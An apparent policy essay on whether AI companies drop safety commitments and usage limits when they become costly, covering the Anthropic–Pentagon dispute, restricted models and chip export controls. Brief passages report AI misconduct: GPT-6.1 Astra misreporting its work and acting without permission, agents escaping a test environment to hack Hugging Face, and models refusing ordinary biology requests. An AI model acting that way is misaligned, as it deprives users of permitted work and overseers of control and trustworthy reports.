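The newest promises do not mention stopping. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement at the White House on September 29, 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls.

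The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

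Sorting the main promises by what they demand gives a fairly consistent picture.

| Promise | What it costs the company | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and reports on risk | Staff time and some embarrassment | Five leading companies publish frameworks, and Anthropic has added Risk Reports |
| Hire an external auditor | Fees, and access for outsiders | Six companies have until December 31 |
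| Find weaknesses in safeguards better than paid outsiders do | A research project | Anthropic finished in October, almost three months early |
| Keep ASL-3 safeguards | Continuing work on security and screening | In force since May 2025, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| Protect model weights from foreign states | Very high, and perhaps impossible alone | Anthropic now only recommends it to the industry |
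| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Falling behind rivals | Four companies have weakened or dropped it |

The testing goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was not trivial. The company had only "moderate confidence" that it could build a system to match everyone in its reward program for outside testers at finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. But better testing also improves a product that Anthropic wants to sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company next plans to publish a policy proposal on the speed of AI development. This would also require little sacrifice, since publishing a proposal would not by itself slow development.

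The pattern supports the weak and dynamic versions of the thesis, but the table fits two explanations. The promises that failed required the largest sacrifices and would have harmed a company most if its rivals did not make them too. Companies may have abandoned them because they wanted the capability too much to give it up under any terms, or because nobody had offered to stop with them. Only a serious offer of a verified joint pause would show which explanation is right. Reporting has also had legal support that stopping has not, since California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks.

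## Do AI companies refuse uses that customers will pay for?

Usage policies, a company's rules on what customers may do with its models, are easier to test than promises to pause. Outsiders can only guess what a company would give up by keeping a promise to pause, but sometimes a known customer has offered money for a use that a company's policy forbids. The US military is the most important example. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), nine notable AI firms together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their Pentagon work in the last fiscal year.

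### OpenAI and Google drop their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" by name. The company then replaced the ban with a general rule against using its service to harm people, which still mentioned weapons but not the military. OpenAI said that broad principles were easier to remember, and that some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, fit its mission.

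In February 2025, Google dropped a more specific promise. It had pledged in 2018 not to use AI for certain kinds of surveillance, or for technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but rules out no particular use. Its executives argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Anthropic later gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

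Both companies had changed their rules before July 2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The bans lasted while the military had little use for language models, and both were gone by the time they would have cost the companies a big sale. The dynamic version of the obsolescence thesis predicts this pattern. The timing doesn't prove that the companies changed their rules to win contracts, since neither gave that as its reason.

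The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, which the outlet sued to obtain. The four AI companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to give the Pentagon advice as well as software. All four contracts mention refining models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. But "autonomous systems" could cover supply drones as well as weapons.

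Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. If they are right, the drafts are still some evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

### What Anthropic accepted and what it refused

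Anthropic did a good deal of military work before its dispute with the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that both sides accept. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic began supplying them with special models called Claude Gov. The military's usage policy was looser than the ordinary one and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on other countries' computers.

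Two prohibitions on the military's use of Claude remained throughout, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either rule and could not see how the military was using the model.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of citizens. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic objected that a government could use AI to learn far more about its citizens than legislators had expected, without breaking existing law.

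On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

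Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

The refusal put much more than Anthropic's $200 million agreement at risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Anthropic had an interest in making the harm look large. Still, it knew about the threat when it refused, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

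In the inequality, *S* is the penalty for breaking a limit. Here the government threatened to penalize Anthropic for keeping one, so giving in was worth more than the contract alone. Anthropic refused anyway, which is better evidence against the strong version of the thesis than any promise to pause, because the company had a real customer and a lot to lose.

This evidence has weaknesses. If Claude could not control weapons reliably, Anthropic was partly declining to sell something that did not work yet, and it may stop refusing once Claude is reliable. The Pentagon was also demanding freedom from a supplier's rules in general, so its demand does not show how much it wanted either of the two forbidden uses. Anthropic also gave up most of its other restrictions once the customer objected, as the weak version would predict.

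### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about who should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company wanted to restrict the military more than the law does. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company to grant an exception, yet Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to get one for one of the company's limits.

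Michael also doubted that Claude would keep working when the military needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes one episode he relied on, in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. But Claude had refused some requests from government users, including prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then worked to fix the problem.

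Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that a government lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". According to Lawfare, the government also feared that Anthropic might build its moral views into Claude without disclosing them. This worry is reasonable for any model, since a company shapes a model's behavior during training and customers cannot easily inspect the result. But it does not explain why Anthropic would be a greater risk than its competitors, which train their models in much the same way and did not receive the label.

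The government's conduct also makes the fear of sabotage hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he called it a danger. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". By April, other agencies had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

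### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Military procurement statute (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" that may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
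| Ruling | August 27, 2026: the designation was unlawful | September 25, 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The government was reacting to a refused contract term |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after the military installed it. The majority in Washington replied that the military would always need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one in training. It held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and did not accuse Anthropic of bad motives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

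The second ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep Anthropic's products out of defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

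Neither court held that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's terms. Judge Lin wrote that the military was free to choose another supplier. So a complete victory for Anthropic would protect its right to refuse without being punished but would not stop the military from buying the same service elsewhere.

### Personalized campaign targeting

Political campaigns are smaller customers, and Anthropic relaxed a rule that restricted them. Its policy used to forbid "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". For example, a campaign could not give Claude a file on each voter and ask for the message most likely to persuade that person. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old policy with the one that took effect on November 12, 2026, and found that the new policy no longer included this prohibition.

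Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (October 8, 2026) presents the end of the blanket ban as "refocusing" its election rules. Anthropic writes that it updates the policy each year in response to its models' capabilities and customers' feedback, and that most of the latest changes only clarify existing rules, but ending a blanket ban is more than a clarification. Customer feedback may have contributed, but the announcement does not link this change to a request from any campaign.

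There is little direct evidence of how much campaigns wanted the banned uses. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.002 percent, or about five at most, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. The figure probably understates demand, because it comes from the consumer app, while a firm that writes messages to millions of voters would connect its own software to the model. Firms that knew about the ban may also have gone elsewhere without asking.

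The timing does not suggest that Anthropic was seeking election revenue. The ban stayed in force throughout the campaign and ended nine days after the November 3 midterms, when demand was probably near its lowest. Dropping the rule in the summer would have been more profitable. But by waiting, Anthropic avoided the embarrassment of Claude writing targeted messages during a close election, and the rule will still be gone well before the 2028 presidential race.

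Anthropic kept its ban on deceptive campaigns and gathered the scattered rules into a new section. Anthropic reports that state media, official propagandists and private companies had used Claude to invent news sites and operate fake accounts. Some customers clearly want this and broke the rules to get it. The new policy also forbids manipulating the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. Anthropic has its own reason to want that rule, since false sources would make Claude's answers worse.

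Reputation, *M* in the inequality, probably explains the difference between the two election rules. Campaigns in the United States have used data on individual voters for decades, and few people would blame a software company for helping them do it lawfully. A company that helped a foreign government impersonate American voters would face far more anger, and the revenue could hardly make up for it.

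The new policy makes some other limits depend on the customer. Rijo describes programs through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for "adjusted safeguards". Anthropic can then sell a sensitive capability to customers it has vetted and deny it to everyone else, so it gives up less revenue than under a complete ban.

### Does a refusal only move the sale?

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. OpenAI's amended contract for classified networks is dated February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". In May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, and DW reported that ChatGPT and other systems would replace Claude. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists eight companies whose tools the military may put to "lawful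 operational use", including Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

It is less clear whether any of them agreed to the two uses that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, those limits are at least as strict as the ones the Pentagon rejected from Anthropic. But Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Perhaps OpenAI's limits forbid only what the law already forbids, which Anthropic considered inadequate, or perhaps the Pentagon minded the limits less when they came from a company it trusted. The amended contract's "System Oversight" section might settle the question, but the government redacted all of it.

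Another contractor said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). Anthropic's refusal may have helped its rivals get such terms by making the two uses a public issue just as those rivals were negotiating. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, and the Miami Herald reports that hundreds at Google urged their chief executive to reject classified work altogether. Google signed its agreement the same week.

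One company's refusal has little effect when there are many sellers. Suppose eight companies could supply a capability, and each has an 80 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all eight refuse is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so the buyer finds a seller about 83 percent of the time. To lower that to 50 percent, each company would need about a 92 percent chance of refusing.

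Real companies do watch one another. If a refusal wins a company praise and good recruits, others may copy it, and the buyer's chances will be worse than calculated. If the refusal frees up a large contract, as it did here within a day, rivals have more reason to accept.

A refusal can still harm the buyer when the seller's product is better than the rest. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it could not switch at once. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces were using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Identifying targets is not necessarily one of the refused uses, since a person may still decide whether to strike. But when a reporter asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know. If the company cannot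 see how the military uses Claude, nobody outside the government can confirm that the military obeyed the company's two limits.

The military does not need a chatbot company to build an autonomous weapon. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones that run on Nvidia chips. Anthropic's refusal keeps Claude out of such weapons if the military complies, but the capability remains available. A rule that covered every supplier could do more. Governments have discussed one for autonomous weapons, but a company cannot impose it on its competitors.

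The supply chain label may make future refusals less likely. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment whenever they turn down a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Karen Henderson, the judge who dissented, said that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's terms or risk being called a threat to national security too.

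## Have companies withheld powerful capabilities?

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly because other companies sold similar models. When a company with a clear lead keeps its best model to itself, buyers can't get a similar one elsewhere, so these cases look like the strongest counterexamples to the obsolescence thesis. How strong they are depends on how much revenue the company gave up. A company that withholds a model for good loses all the revenue from it, while one that delays a release loses only some weeks or months of sales. Selling only to approved customers may cost even less if those customers have the most money.

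The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two computer science graduates had already published their own copy, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The next year it offered customers access to GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Delaying GPT-2 cost OpenAI little revenue, because it did not yet sell access to its models in 2019.

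### Who got Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Although it was a general-purpose model, Anthropic thought it was so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a full report on a model without putting it on sale, and the company announced no plans to sell it widely.

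Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos preview through a program to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the program started with nearly 50 partners and later invited about 150 more organizations.

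These partners were paying customers. An unofficial guide, Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the price as $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus 4.7. If partners paid that, the model was worth much more to them than the best permitted alternative. Anthropic was selling the capability to some of the world's richest companies while keeping it from everyone else, which is closer to denial than to self-restraint. The price also suggests that the model was expensive to run, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve the general public anyway.

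The public waited nine weeks, until June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide with safeguards that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology. A US export order soon took it off the market for almost three weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes its return on July 1 with stricter safeguards, which pass some cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model.

By November the public and the approved customers were using the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 is the public version, with safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas, while vetted organizations get Mythos 5.2. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access without an invitation. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about two thirds less than the reported price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic also runs its own security product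 on the model.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had meanwhile found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about as capable as Mythos Preview in cyberattacks. Anthropic does not give competition as its reason for widening access, and better safeguards or cheaper computing could also explain the change. But a company that holds back a model prevents less harm and loses more customers once a competitor has a similar one.

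AISI also concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. A company that wants to sell a model that programs better will therefore tend to build one that hacks better too. It would have to give up one of its most valuable products to avoid building the hacking ability, but it would lose much less by restricting who can use it.

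The restriction on the most advanced hacking abilities of Anthropic's AI is still in force after eight months. This is some evidence against the strong claim that restrictions last only where nobody wants the capability, because plenty of people outside the program would pay for those abilities. But many of them are criminals, whose business would be a liability for Anthropic, and legitimate security teams can apply for access.

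### What the hacking ability is worth

In December 2026 AISI published its best evidence so far of what the newest models can do, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with help from a security firm, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

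| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real attack on a similar company would probably be harder. Progress had still been fast. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an older test on a small, weakly defended network, and AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

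An attacker who can break into a hardened network for $168 doesn't need a large ransom to make a profit. A defender can use the same ability to find the weaknesses first. Both have reason to want it, and the launch partners' willingness to join Glasswing suggests that defenders do.

There are signs that attackers want powerful models too. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to easily obtained hacking software, combined with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. We would expect an illegal market in access if people want models that companies will not sell them. But the agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, not new ones. Many criminals evidently do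 well enough with ordinary tools, so the best withheld model may offer them less than the AISI test suggests.

### Moonshot removes some of a model's skill

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot check its customers first. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and planned to let anyone download it by early November, so it left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

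Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement over K3 and released the rest. The cuts also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which would matter more to an attacker who needs the hardest tasks.

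Moonshot probably lost few customers because of the cuts. It kept the general programming material, and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of AI coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Keeping that material may also explain why the cuts removed so little hacking skill, if AISI is right that the skill comes with programming ability.

The cuts put Kimi behind a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test. Kimi would have beaten it without them, so Moonshot gave up a lead that some buyers would have valued. But anyone who wants a better hacking model than Kimi can download DeepSeek's.

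Moonshot may have had other reasons for the cuts. Baptista notes that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, and a company that expects such a rule has reason to comply early. This restriction is harder to reverse than a vetting program, because Moonshot would have to retrain the model. It is not permanent, though, because Moonshot cannot stop other developers from training a downloaded copy further to try to restore the missing capabilities.

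### Biological weapons

Anthropic has kept its strictest safeguards against helping people make biological weapons in force since May 2025, through several generations of models. These safeguards look like a success for self-restraint, but the obsolescence thesis easily explains them, because almost no paying customer wants this help. A terrorist might value the capability enormously, but no company could build a business on selling it to terrorists, so *V* is small for the company deciding whether to restrict it.

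The restriction becomes more costly when it also affects legitimate biologists, some of whom work for rich drug companies. When Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, users complained that it refused basic biology questions. Anthropic said it would try to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

Nobody seems to have published a study of how much the safeguards hinder working biologists. The closest measurement is Anthropic's comparison of its two versions of the same model on a set of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2, which has the public safeguards, scored 74.6 percent, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene, so the safeguards made the public version fail about seven more tasks in a thousand.

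That average loss of 0.7 percentage points could understate the loss in biology, because the tasks cover other sciences too. If a tenth of the tasks were in biology and the safeguards affected only those, the loss in biology would be 7 percentage points. For protein design, which matters to drug companies, Anthropic gives a score of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 but none for the public version.

Anthropic loses little revenue to its biology safeguards, because approved life scientists can still buy access to the useful capabilities that are blocked for everyone else. This makes the safeguards easier to maintain, but it also makes them weaker evidence that companies will give up something valuable.

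### OpenAI delays one model and cancels another

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI expanded testing and paused some work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

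OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release GPT-6 Astra, and did so on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. It used the time to add safeguards, much as Anthropic had done before releasing Fable. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flagged as high risk.

OpenAI gave up more with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not release it. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

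These problems also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. If an AI agent's reports are unreliable, a customer who gives it a long task has to check all of its work. An agent that exceeds its instructions can also cause damage that the customer must pay for. For many businesses, GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worth little more, and perhaps less, than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

OpenAI also had reason to worry about its reputation. That summer, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks. The company was also preparing for an expected sale of shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so another incident with a model that didn't follow instructions would have come at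 a bad time.

OpenAI still gave up a finished model with advantages that some customers would surely have paid for. The loss was brief, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after canceling its predecessor.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity but still sold it, with safeguards, so dangerous hacking ability did not keep it off the market. Unreliability did keep a model off the market. This fits the thesis, since customers want a model that is good at cybersecurity, not one that deceives them. It also fits a safety explanation, because a company can screen requests for help with hacking, but deception is harder to screen out when it may occur during any ordinary task. A better test would be a model that customers found reliable but OpenAI refused to sell because of its capabilities. OpenAI has not yet withheld such a model.

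### Withheld, delayed or sold to fewer people

The cases differ in how long the public waited and in what it could get instead.

| Capability | What the company did | When the public got it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The full GPT-2 | Delayed it | After about nine months |
| Mythos Preview's general abilities | Sold them to partners first | After nine weeks, with Fable 5 |
| The Mythos models' most advanced hacking abilities | Sells them to approved customers | Anthropic still restricts them after eight months |
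| GPT-6 Astra | Delayed it | After less than four weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld it | After about seven weeks, with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | Withheld it | A rival's open model scores between the two versions |

In most known cases, companies delayed a capability or sold it to fewer people. Only GPT-6.1 Astra and the uncut version of Kimi stayed off the market altogether, and in both cases buyers could soon get a close substitute. No company in these cases permanently gave up a reliable model that was clearly better than anything else on sale. A company may have done so in secret, but companies also hide models to conceal their progress from rivals, so a hidden model would not be clear evidence of restraint.

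A delay can be useful even if the capability eventually reaches everyone. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a temporary head start. How long it can last depends partly on how quickly open models catch up, since attackers can use them without passing any company's checks. AISI found that in 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that these findings did not predict how soon open models would match the larger advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

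Defenders also have to use the time well. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that flaws are now found faster than people can confirm, report and fix them. An attacker who gets a similar model can exploit any that have not yet been fixed.

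## Do export controls restrict what is wanted most?

Anthropic decides for itself which customers may buy Mythos, but under export controls a government decides, often over the seller's objections. Since October 2022 the United States has used these controls to keep the best AI chips from China. The controls are strictest on the chips that Chinese companies want most, which appears to be the opposite of what the obsolescence thesis predicts. It is doubtful, though, whether the United States is restraining itself at all, because American companies use the same chips in enormous numbers.

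### How a performance threshold works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, mostly controls chips by performance rather than by name. Its main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

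The 2022 rule covered chips that reached a score of 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. A later notice in the Federal Register justifies such controls by citing the military uses of AI, including electronic warfare, and China's pursuit of AI for mass surveillance.

Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections, and in 2023 it offered them the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same change. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the connection test, which barred both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which further controls began.

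A company that knows which measure the export controls use can design a chip that scores low on it but is still useful. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory faster, and memory speed often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed licenses to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and connected the reversal to trade talks over rare earths. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

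Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse any license to sell the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200 and other chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the government seems to have set the limits to fit existing products.

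Sellers may export the chips to China only if an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment, their exports there do not exceed half of what they have shipped to American customers, and they do not delay any American order. The US government also charges 25 percent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) explains that the government can collect this as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, because a Taiwanese company makes them.

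### Did permission come as the chips aged?

If the United States allows a chip to be exported once it has a better one, its export controls fit a version of the obsolescence thesis. The table compares the main Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's own specifications.

| Chip | Released | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Barred it in 2022, opened it to case-by-case review in January 2026 |
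| A800 | 2022 | 5,000 | 2,000 | Allowed it at first, barred it in October 2023 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Barred it in 2022, opened it to case-by-case review in January 2026 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Allowed it at first, barred it in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Allowed it at first, stopped sales in April 2025, relented in July 2025 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Barred it at first, opened it to case-by-case review in January 2026 |
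| B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Has barred it throughout |

The H200 fits this explanation. By the time the government allowed sales, American customers could buy Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead. The A800 and H800 don't fit, because the government allowed them when they were new and barred them within a year. The H20 doesn't fit either, because it didn't become noticeably more outdated between April and July of 2025.

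The performance gap that the government required also shrank. When the H20 went on sale, it had about 15 percent of the processing performance of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. The H200 has about 44 percent of the B200's. Aging can't explain why the United States became willing to sell China a chip so much closer to the best. AsiaOne's account suggests a political reason, since the change followed a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

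Congress may soon write the distinction between old and new chips into law. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that lawmakers were moving to put three export control measures into the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed agreed on December 3. The bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Voters seem to support this. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) describes a poll in which 57 percent wanted strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent did not.

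### Renting chips abroad

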